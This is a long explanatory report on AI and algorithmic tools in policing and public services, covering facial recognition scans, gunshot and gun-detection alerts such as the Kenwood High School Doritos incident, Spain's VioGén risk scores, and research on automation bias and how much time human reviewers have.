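Agents who detained a woman during an operation in Oregon scanned her face twice with a facial recognition app, which returned two different names, according to an official's court testimony. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that neither name was hers. Even without knowing her identity, the agents could have known that at least one result was wrong because the names differed.

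Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that immigration officials had told his staff they regarded a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a foreigner. This is a politician's account of a private briefing, not a published rule, and it does not show how often officers have ignored such evidence. If it is accurate, the agency gives a face search more weight than the written policies in Fargo, Jacksonville Beach or Florence allowed, and no judge or prosecutor checks the match before an officer acts on it in the street.

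A person also cannot refuse the scan, according to an internal document that 404 Media obtained, and the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued the department over its immigration operations, including the scanning of residents' faces. They said officers had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times.

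## Gunshot and weapon alarms that send armed police

Unlike facial recognition, which gives officers a possible name, gunshot sensors and gun-detecting cameras usually give them only a location, and the officers arrive expecting someone armed. In October 2025, police handcuffed a 16-year-old at gunpoint outside a school near Baltimore after software mistook his bag of crisps for a gun. School and police officials had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

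### How sensors locate a bang

ShotSpotter is a gunshot detection system that operated in more than 100 American cities by 2021. It uses a network of outdoor acoustic sensors. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), an algorithm flags noises that resemble gunfire, and the system locates their source from the angle and time at which the sound reached several sensors.

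The timing method uses differences in when a sound reaches each sensor, because no sensor records when the gun was fired. Suppose sensor B stands 1,000 metres east of sensor A, and sensor C stands 1,000 metres north of A. A bang reaches B 0.89 seconds after A, and C 0.50 seconds after A. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so the source is about 305 metres closer to A than to B, and about 170 metres closer to A than to C. Each difference places the source somewhere on a curve, and the two curves cross at one point, 300 metres east and 400 metres north of A. If an echo delayed one arrival by a tenth of a second, the corresponding difference would be wrong by 34 metres, enough to send officers to the wrong building.

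A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether it is gunfire. Fireworks are a common problem because their sound is similarly sharp and carries about as far. If the employee confirms the alert, it appears on police screens and on the phones of officers who have the app. In Chicago, an analyst reported confirmed alerts to the city's dispatchers, who sent a patrol at once, but officers with the app could set off without waiting for the dispatchers.

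### How cameras detect a gun

Gun-detection software runs on a school's existing security cameras. It uses the same general kind of machine learning as Maven, in which a model labels each object in a video frame, for example as a dog, a person or a possible gun. TechSpot reports that the company ZeroEyes trained its model on images of more than 100 types of firearm.

*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the system Baltimore County uses. Omnilert's software estimates how likely an object is to be a threat, and the company's monitoring staff review alerts above a threshold. They forward some of these to the school, which decides whether to call the police. Other systems alert the police as soon as a reviewer has confirmed the image. *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (Undark, 2026) reports a claim that officers are dispatched less than five seconds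 after the first image, which leaves the reviewer almost no time to doubt the software. ZeroEyes flagged a clarinet as a gun at a Florida school even though its analysts are supposed to catch such mistakes.

These cameras can also only detect a gun that is in view. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing one student and wounding another before he shot himself. Omnilert's software was running but did not raise an alert because the gun was not visible to any connected camera, so lowering the threshold would not have helped. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that it had not properly disclosed such limits.

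### The alert at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen was waiting for a lift with three friends after football practice on 20 October 2025, eating Doritos their coach had given them. Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the movement, position and angle of his hand had triggered the alert, according to The Banner. The company also blamed the lighting and the bag's colouring. Its monitoring staff thought the image looked like a gun and forwarded it.

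Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
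| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Only the central safety office was supposed to act on it. Principals received alerts and cancellations to keep them informed. Kenwood's principal, Kate Smith, opened the link in her text message, watched the video and enlarged a frame. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. Smith told investigators that she had tried to contact the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

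The pupils' lawyers say she sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the alert. That would explain how the error persisted after the alert was cancelled, since cancelling an alert does not change a screenshot of it. The message also became more alarming as people passed it on. Officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", although the only evidence was a doubtful image.

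*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the pupils' lawsuit. According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Allen said he had wondered whether he was about to die. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem".

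The officers seem to have studied the picture only then. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several of them concluded it looked more like a bag than a weapon. Omnilert's spokesman said most people would still take it for a gun. The company has not released the image, citing its privacy policy, so the public cannot judge. If the officers had examined the image on the way, they might have approached four teenagers differently.

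### What the company and the county changed

Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Omnilert expressed regret but said "the process functioned as intended". The school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said the program had done what it was supposed to do, and the police called their response appropriate and proportionate. The company's defence holds for the first two minutes, when human reviewers caught the software's mistake, but not for the next 17, when nobody made sure the correction reached the people who were about to act.

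After county councilman Julian Jones asked for a review, the school system and the police promised annual training and reminders of the rules. Principals must now take concerns to senior officials instead of the school's police officer. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, alerts through Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and a review of how many people receive them. He could not confirm that staff had received the original training, because the school system provided no attendance records. The school system said it would adopt his recommendations and had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

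Charles County, also in Maryland, has used Omnilert since 2023 but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had not had a false positive, though this is his own count and his district is much smaller than Kenwood's. Still, his arrangement would have kept the Kenwood alert from reaching the police the way it did. Training relies on a principal remembering the rules while looking at what may be a gun.

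The four pupils, all Black, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order stopping the use of such systems until the county has proper procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the pupils, recommends in *Omnilert* that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

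The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider race. This is weak evidence, because a British government model for benefit advances did not use nationality but still flagged foreign claimants more than twice as often as British ones. Settling the matter would require comparing false alert rates for pupils of different races. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which could not be determined by testing the software.

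### How many gun alerts are right

Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts they forwarded to the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The lawsuit treats the rest as false positives, but Matthews points out that some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

According to the lawsuit, the software also gave a 90% probability that a gun was present at Kenwood. That figure was probably a poor estimate of the real odds. If nine in ten alerts with that score really showed a gun, such alerts must have been very rare, or police would have been needed far more often. Someone who reads "90%" on a phone could easily assume it is accurate.

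A school might reasonably accept a hundred false alarms to catch one gun if each ends with a safety officer looking at a photograph. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that one district's system identified six real firearms, which is some sign of a benefit. But Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial systems work in schools or elsewhere. Education Week (2026) reports that supporters are nevertheless proposing to make AI weapon detection compulsory, and that no federal agency tracks its use.

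### What the audits of ShotSpotter counted

Official figures for gunshot detection are older but much more complete. Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 that the company had confirmed as probable gunfire and that led to a police response. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. That is 9.1% of all the alerts, which is the inspector general's headline figure, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

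The share was similar in New York. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) reports that 13% of alerts were confirmed shootings, with monthly shares ranging from 8% to 20% in the months auditors reviewed. Officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. Joseph and Carrion (2024), in *New report shows NYPD responding to thousands of false alarms via ShotSpotter*, report that officers spent nearly 430 hours on such calls that month, roughly half an hour per alert.

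ShotSpotter still met its targets in New York, because the targets focused on missed shootings. The comptroller argued that the contract gave the company a strong incentive to overreport, since it faced no penalty for false positives. A company with that incentive has good reason to tell its reviewers to forward doubtful sounds to the police. The auditors recommended standards that also counted unconfirmed alerts, and the police neither agreed nor disagreed. The police rejected a recommendation to evaluate the system more fully before renewing the contract (New York City Comptroller, 2024).

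The comptroller, Brad Lander, later refused to register the renewal. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* gives mainly legal grounds, including a breach of the city's procurement rules, but also cites the audit. The city would have spent more than $54 million on the service by the end of 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. Chicago had extended its $33 million contract eight months before its inspector general reported. Mayor Brandon Johnson ended Chicago's use of ShotSpotter in September 2024.

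### When officers find nothing

The company said the New York audit used the wrong metrics, and it has a point, because a lack of evidence at the scene does not prove the alarm was false. Someone can fire into the air and drive away. A revolver leaves no cartridge cases behind, and officers searching in the dark may miss those from a pistol.

Neither audit measured how often police find evidence after a real shooting, so the share of alerts that were real can't be calculated from them. If police find evidence after a share *e* of real shootings, and never find it where nobody fired, then the share of Chicago's alerts that were real was 10.9% divided by *e*.

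| Police find evidence after | Share of Chicago alerts that were real gunfire |
|---|---|
| 50% of real shootings | 22% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 12% | 91% |

The company claims 97% accuracy, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). If that is true of these alerts, police found evidence after only about one in nine real shootings. This is possible, but the audits do not support it any more than they support a false alarm rate of 90%. Someone could narrow the range of possible false alarm rates by firing test shots and setting off fireworks at known places without telling the reviewers.

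This uncertainty harms the people police stop. An alert from a gunshot sensor carries no description of a gunman, so anyone nearby may look like a suspect, and a passer-by cannot prove that nobody fired. The Kenwood alert at least had a picture to check. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer, told Undark that AI weapon detectors are "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines", since an alert gives officials a reason to search someone. The same worry applies to gunshot sensors.

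In Chicago, about one in 48 alerts (1,056) shared an event number with a documented stop. This rate is low, but it excludes stops that officers did not record or filed under another number. A keyword search found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned the system but matched none of the alerts. The Chicago Office of Inspector General sampled reports and found many in which officers referred to the general frequency of alerts in the area. It concluded that the technology had changed how some officers perceived people in areas with frequent alerts. If many of the alerts were false, a neighbourhood could gain a reputation for gunfire partly because of fireworks, and police could search its residents because of that reputation.

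### Faster help for the wounded

Supporters' best argument is that sensors can bring help when nobody calls. The Chicago report cites research from Washington, published by the Brookings Institution in 2016, which found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents led to an emergency call. But the researchers counted gunfire using ShotSpotter's own data, so any false alerts would make that percentage too low. People are also more likely to call when someone is wounded than when shots are fired into the air. The number of victims who would get help only because of a sensor is therefore probably much smaller than the figure suggests.

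In *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, a reply on the company's website, Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) point out that New York had 487 gunshot victims in the first half of 2024 and argue for using every available tool. Studies of wider outcomes are less encouraging. After St. Louis installed sensors, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%, but crime did not fall significantly. Emergency calls about shots fired fell by about 30%, perhaps because residents assumed the police already knew. If so, police may be losing descriptions of gunmen and wounded people that sensors cannot provide.

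A study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 found no significant effect of gunshot sensors on gun homicides. This counts against the idea that faster aid saves large numbers of lives, but the study could easily have missed a small benefit. In a county with 200 gun homicides a year, the count typically varies by about 14 through chance alone, so a reduction of five would not stand out. A better test would follow individual victims and compare how soon they reached hospital, and how many survived, with and without a sensor alert.

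## Spain's VioGén: when a low risk score leaves someone unprotected

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or ex-partner. Its worst mistakes are scores that are too low, because a woman who needs protection may then get little more than advice and some phone numbers. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites government figures showing that, since 2007, partners or ex-partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén.

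### From interview to risk level

VioGén is both a decision support system and a case file that police, courts, prisons and social services share. The Interior Ministry's security department sets out the current procedure in a protocol (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). An officer interviews the woman, looks for other evidence such as witnesses and documents, and fills in a questionnaire before she leaves the station. Each answer is "yes", "no" or "don't know". The questions cover threats to harm her, extreme jealousy, the man's violent history or addictions, and whether she has said she wants to leave him.

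Software uses the answers to assign one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or extreme. It uses no machine learning, and its cut-offs stay the same as new cases come in. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes an "actuarial" model, which uses statistics to link the answers to the probability of new violence.

A wrong answer can lower the risk level. In an invented example, death threats add four points, jealousy adds two, and medium risk starts at five. A jealous man who has threatened to kill his wife scores six, so she is rated medium risk. If she is too frightened to mention the threats, the officer marks "don't know", the total falls to two and she is rated low risk. The protocol tells officers to keep "don't know" answers to a minimum.

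Officers may raise the level if they have evidence that the form does not cover. They may not lower it.

### What each level provides

The case numbers in the table are for 31 October 2026 and come from Elia (2026), *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Active cases | Main police measures | Routine review within |
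|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | 90 days, or 60 with a court order in force |
| Medium | 16,405 | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school | 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | Frequent random surveillance of the man; request for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | Permanent police protection; intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

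Police could not give everyone the highest level of protection. Guarding one woman around the clock takes about five officers working in shifts, so guarding every woman rated low risk would take almost 450,000 officers. VioGén had 31,352 police users at the start of 2025.

When the risk level is low and no court order is in force, police can also close the case once they have contacted the woman, reassessed her risk and concluded that another attack is unlikely. She is also less likely to learn that other women have reported the same man, because officers may tell her only if her level is high or extreme, or medium with an alert for lethal violence, and several other conditions apply.

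VioGén issues one alert when certain answers together suggest very serious or lethal violence, and another when a victim's children may be in danger. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025), both occur only in cases rated medium risk or above. A low total score would therefore prevent both alerts, unless the software raises the risk level when it detects such a combination of answers.

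### The 2025 revision

The Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) dates the new platform, VioGén-2, to October 2024 and the new protocol to 1 July 2025. The most visible change was the removal of a fifth risk level, "no apreciado", usually translated as negligible risk. According to the protocol, the name was inaccurate because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. Interior Ministry figures in The Star's article show that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk had reported new harm.

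The protocol now defines low risk by comparison with other victims of partner violence, so a woman in the low group may still be in much more danger than women in general. Officers must tell her the risk level and which factors matter most in her case, and record that they have done so. If they only use the word "low", she could easily take it as reassurance.

The label for the lowest risk level changed more than the protection women received. Under the old rules, according to Ministerio de Igualdad, a woman at negligible risk got the same police measures as anyone else who filed a complaint, and a review every three months. A woman at low risk without a court order now waits up to 90 days for a review, though police must also contact her. The lowest-risk group did not shrink either. VioGén classed 83% of active cases as facing little risk in 2024, and the low level held 85% in October 2025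 and 84% a year later.

For the most dangerous cases, the protocol relies partly on the courts. An alert for lethal violence comes with a recommendation that the judge order a forensic assessment, and police normally wait at least seven days before reassessing a medium or high case, partly to leave time for it. Elia reports 14,037 cases in this category in October 2026. That month a specialist prosecutor called VioGén-2 a "good" tool, but *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reported that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist, so many of these assessments are unlikely to be ready within a week.

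### The women who were killed

The best-known evidence of failure predates the revision and comes from a judicial review of 98 killings. In 55 of them, VioGén had scored the woman's risk as negligible or low, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 747*. Lobna Hemid's husband murdered her after VioGén rated her risk as low. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes the killing of a woman with a medium score.

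Elia reports that partners or ex-partners had killed 47 women in 2026 by 23 November, 13 of whom had previously filed a complaint. Police had probably never scored most of the other 34. Eight of the victims had restraining orders in force. Courts had already recognised the danger to these eight, so a higher score would have helped them only if it had led to better enforcement. To judge the new version of VioGén, outsiders would need to know the risk level each of the 13 women received at her last assessment.

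A poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues raises the possibility that women born abroad may also look safer than they are because fewer of them report a second attack. A system that measures danger by repeat reports would then underestimate the danger they face. Deaths are much harder to miss, and from 2015 to 2021 the researchers found five times as many women killed after an earlier complaint among those born abroad as among those born in Spain. They propose a separate scale, called H, to estimate the danger of homicide.

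### How officers and judges used the score

Officers could raise the risk level, but The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that they almost always accepted the software's result, in about 95% of cases according to officials.

That figure does not prove automation bias, because officers should agree with a good score most of the time. But they also have a reason not to raise a low score, since the measures for each level are compulsory and a higher level means more work for their unit. elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022) reports that an outside audit criticised assessments that took the available police resources into account. Under the 2025 protocol, officers who cannot provide the required protection must inform their superiors and record the problem in VioGén-2. If officers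 follow this rule, investigators can at least see where protection fell short.

Judges can correct a police assessment by granting a restraining order, but they also see the VioGén score. In 2016 a judge denied Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

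AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a similar refusal. A woman it calls Itziar P. asked a judge to stop her daughters' father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls while they were staying with him. In each case the judge treated the police rating as evidence, so a mistake in that rating weakened the judicial review that might have caught it.

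### What the auditors could see

From 2018 the auditing organisation Eticas repeatedly offered the ministry a free, confidential audit from the inside, but the ministry did not agree, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas then audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which campaigns against gender violence. The BBC reports that the auditors interviewed survivors and used public information, including court data on women who had been killed.

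Critics said VioGén was secretive, asked rigid questions and underestimated psychological violence. *The External Audit of the VioGen System*, by Eticas, concludes that VioGén ranked women's risk too low.

Interviews are good evidence that women found the questions rigid, and the court data show that some women with low scores were killed, but neither can show how often the scores were wrong. To measure that, the auditors needed the scores and later histories of all the women, including the large majority who were not attacked again. Eticas acknowledges that it had no access to the relevant data. Even its information on deaths was incomplete. It identified 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had previously reported abuse, while the government's figures list 247 from 2007 to 2024.

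### Would officers do better without it?

The deaths don't show whether the software is better than officers' own judgment, because nobody knows how officers would have rated the same women unaided. Suppose police can closely protect 1,000 of 10,000 women, and 100 of the 10,000 will be attacked. Suppose also that the software puts 45 of those 100 in the protected group and leaves out 55. The software is an improvement if officers working alone would have picked out 30 of the 100, but it makes things worse if they would have picked out 60, and the same 55 women are left out in both cases.

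In a fair test, officers would write down their own estimate before seeing the software's. Researchers would then track what happened to the women and check which estimate better identified those who were attacked. They would have to count assaults as well as killings, because chance alone can easily move a yearly total of 13 deaths up or down by three or four. They would also need a source other than police reports, such as interviews or hospital records, to find later attacks that women had not reported to the police.

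Police protection makes it harder to study how accurate the scores are. If police guard a woman because her score is high and the man then stays away, the score may look like a false positive even though it helped protect her. Researchers would therefore have to compare women who received similar protection.

The existing figures suggest that the score carries some information. If it were meaningless, about 81 of the 98 women in the judicial review should have had a negligible or low score, because 83% of active cases did. The actual number was 55. By these figures, a woman at medium level or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one below it, even though police were supposed to protect her more. This estimate is rough because the deaths and the active cases come from different periods and a woman's level can change. It also reflects the whole procedure, including the officers'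 answers and corrections, so it cannot separate the software's contribution from theirs.

AlgorithmWatch similarly credits the system with "reasonable performance indexes" and writes that nobody believes things would be better without it. This supports keeping a structured assessment, but it does not show that the current questions or cut-offs are the best available.

The Interior Ministry defends VioGén as a way of turning scientific evidence into protection. It also points to the system's scale, with more than 7.1 million police assessments of over 831,500 women by January 2025. In an undated speech reported by El Periódico de Ceuta's *El sistema VioGén, modelo de referencia internacional*, the interior minister credited it with personal safety plans for 630,000 women and children. These totals measure how much work police have done and give little indication of how many attacks they prevented.

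The number of killings has fallen somewhat. The Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* counts 48 in 2025, compared with an average of 58 a year since 2003 (1,343 in total). VioGén may have contributed, but so may shelters, court orders, electronic tags and changes in how willing women are to leave or report violent men.

### What families can win and learn

González Escarraman's family sued the state for failing to assess her danger properly and protect her, and won in 2020. Under Spanish law, the state can be liable for harm caused by its public services without proof that a particular official was at fault. Relatives therefore do not have to prove whether the error came from the questionnaire, the software or the officer who accepted its result, but they may also win compensation without learning which of them failed.

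Under the 2025 protocol, the police file includes every indicator the officer marked and the resulting risk level, and it goes to the judge and the prosecutor. Relatives who join the criminal case can normally read it. They might find, for example, that an officer marked "no" for threats the woman had described to her sister. To find out whether that answer changed her risk level, they would also need the weights and cut-offs used to calculate it.

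After a killing, a specialist police unit must add a full report to VioGén-2, which public bodies use. The ministry also has a board that reviews fatal cases to improve its procedures. Relatives depend much more on the criminal case, but sometimes there is no trial, as when the father of Itziar P.'s daughters killed them and then threw himself out of a window.

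## Human approval: what experiments show and who is responsible

Spanish police accept VioGén's result about 95% of the time, and an Israeli officer said he approved targets after about 20 seconds each. Agencies present such approvals as a safeguard. Experiments suggest that people catch some of a system's mistakes, but how many depends on what else they know, how long they have and how hard it is to disagree. The organisation controls most of these conditions, which affects who is responsible when someone approves a bad output.

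### Friend or enemy

Automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion (rejecting advice that deserves trust), can both cause deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, partly because a Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft and its operators relied on the automated settings by default. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification.

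Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

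Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Slight knowledge may make people more trusting than none. About half the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Most participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

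In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the civilians switched to the wrong answer about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%. These figures are adjusted for sex, age, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

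The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. The number of rounds used to calculate it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

The cadets' result is encouraging for armies, but it does not show that training caused it, because the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets also knew more about AI. The experiment may also make human review look better than it is, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first.

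People may also be selective about which advice they accept. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to judge teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits affair, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

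### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

The best evidence from real decisions comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a machine-learning tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier contact with welfare services. It labels the most worrying cases "mandatory", and workers can decline to investigate these only with a supervisor's approval.

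For a time, the tool received some wrong data, often zeros in place of real records, and showed workers wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they referred for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Visits to the families supported these decisions, as social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low and for 15% of the others.

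Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault, although the calls themselves may have justified some of the investigations in the second group. Below the highest scores, the researchers found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates. Human review therefore gave families less protection from unnecessary investigations than it gave children whose scores were too low.

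The comparison is also limited because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the workers' choices against the score the tool should have displayed, which is only an estimate of the danger to a child.

### Doctors with language models

Recent experiments with language models have mostly involved doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

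The model cited sources, and the physicians judged whether each one supported the model's answer. The table shows what the physicians did when only they or only the model had been right.

| Situation | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 35% |

When physicians said a source supported the model's answer, they were 43 percentage points more likely to accept a needed correction and 57 points less likely to resist a mistake. On these figures, sources improve decisions overall only if the model is right in more than 57% of its disagreements with physicians. The sources may not have caused the whole change, because physicians already persuaded by the answer might have been more willing to say that a source supported it.

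Randomised trials of doctors working with language models have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis, and another in which it improved decisions about patient care but took more time. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors using AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. If a reviewer does not improve a system's average accuracy, an agency needs another reason for the review, such as catching rare but terrible errors.

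### What helped reviewers

Independent information was probably the biggest help to the Allegheny workers. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the data the tool had misread were still correct. Staff in the 2024 Child Benefit pilot had a similar advantage because they could check payroll records.

The hotline workers also handled every report, including those with low scores, so they could notice what the tool had missed. Many reviewers see only flagged cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are.

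*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone, but could increase it in other cases. A list of reasons for a flag is therefore most useful if the official can check them quickly.

People who know how often a system is wrong should know when to doubt it. The cadets switched almost twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested (8.5%) as for those described as still in training (4.6%). That was a sensible response to what they had been told, but the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. A misleading sales claim could influence officials in the same way. People can also become careless when a system is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review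 in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

Officials have to be allowed to disagree with an AI system, and doing so has to be reasonably easy. The Allegheny workers left about a third of the "mandatory" reports uninvestigated, although they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. By contrast, Israeli officers said they had to treat Lavender's flags almost as orders, and a Spanish officer who raises a woman's risk level creates more work for his unit. Even a little extra work can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

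Letting officials overrule an algorithm can also let prejudice back into decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which American judges often detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more common, though there may have been too few cases to tell. It did seem to shift people's answers further towards the AI's wrong ones.

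Experts doing their usual work may resist bad advice better than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing clear automation bias had used online workers, who had little stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The bias was weaker or absent when specialists did tasks from their own jobs. This is encouraging for experienced caseworkers with time to think, but a reviewer with a long queue and a daily quota also has a reason to finish quickly.

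### The arithmetic of review time

Before it switches a system on, an organisation can work out how much time its reviewers will have for each case. In a hypothetical unit, 1,000 cases arrive in a day and 20 reviewers are on duty at all times. Together the reviewers have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes, or 28.8 minutes per case.

That average is too generous, because people rest, some decisions need a second opinion and some cases are hard. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those above it.

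| Assumption | Minutes per check |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers work without a break | 28.8 |
| Rest and handovers take a fifth of their time | 23.0 |
| Two people check every case | 11.5 |
| 100 hard cases take each of their two reviewers an hour | 6.1 for the other 900 |

Cases may also arrive unevenly. If 500 arrived in three hours, the 20 reviewers would have an average of 7.2 minutes per case, even with no breaks and no second check.

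The same calculation gives the number of reviewers a proper check requires. If two people each need half an hour per case, 1,000 cases a day take 1,000 hours. If rest and handovers take up a fifth of paid time, the organisation must pay for 1,250 hours a day, which means about 52 people on duty at any moment. With only 20, it can handle about 384 cases a day, so it must hire more people, act on fewer cases or accept a weaker check.

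More time would not always help. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the early reports of 20-second checks in Gaza were probably wrong. They attribute the problem to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. If they are right, the length of the checks was not the main problem there. A longer check also helps little if the reviewer has no new information, as may have happened in the repeated reviews of the Minab school.

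### The responsibility gap

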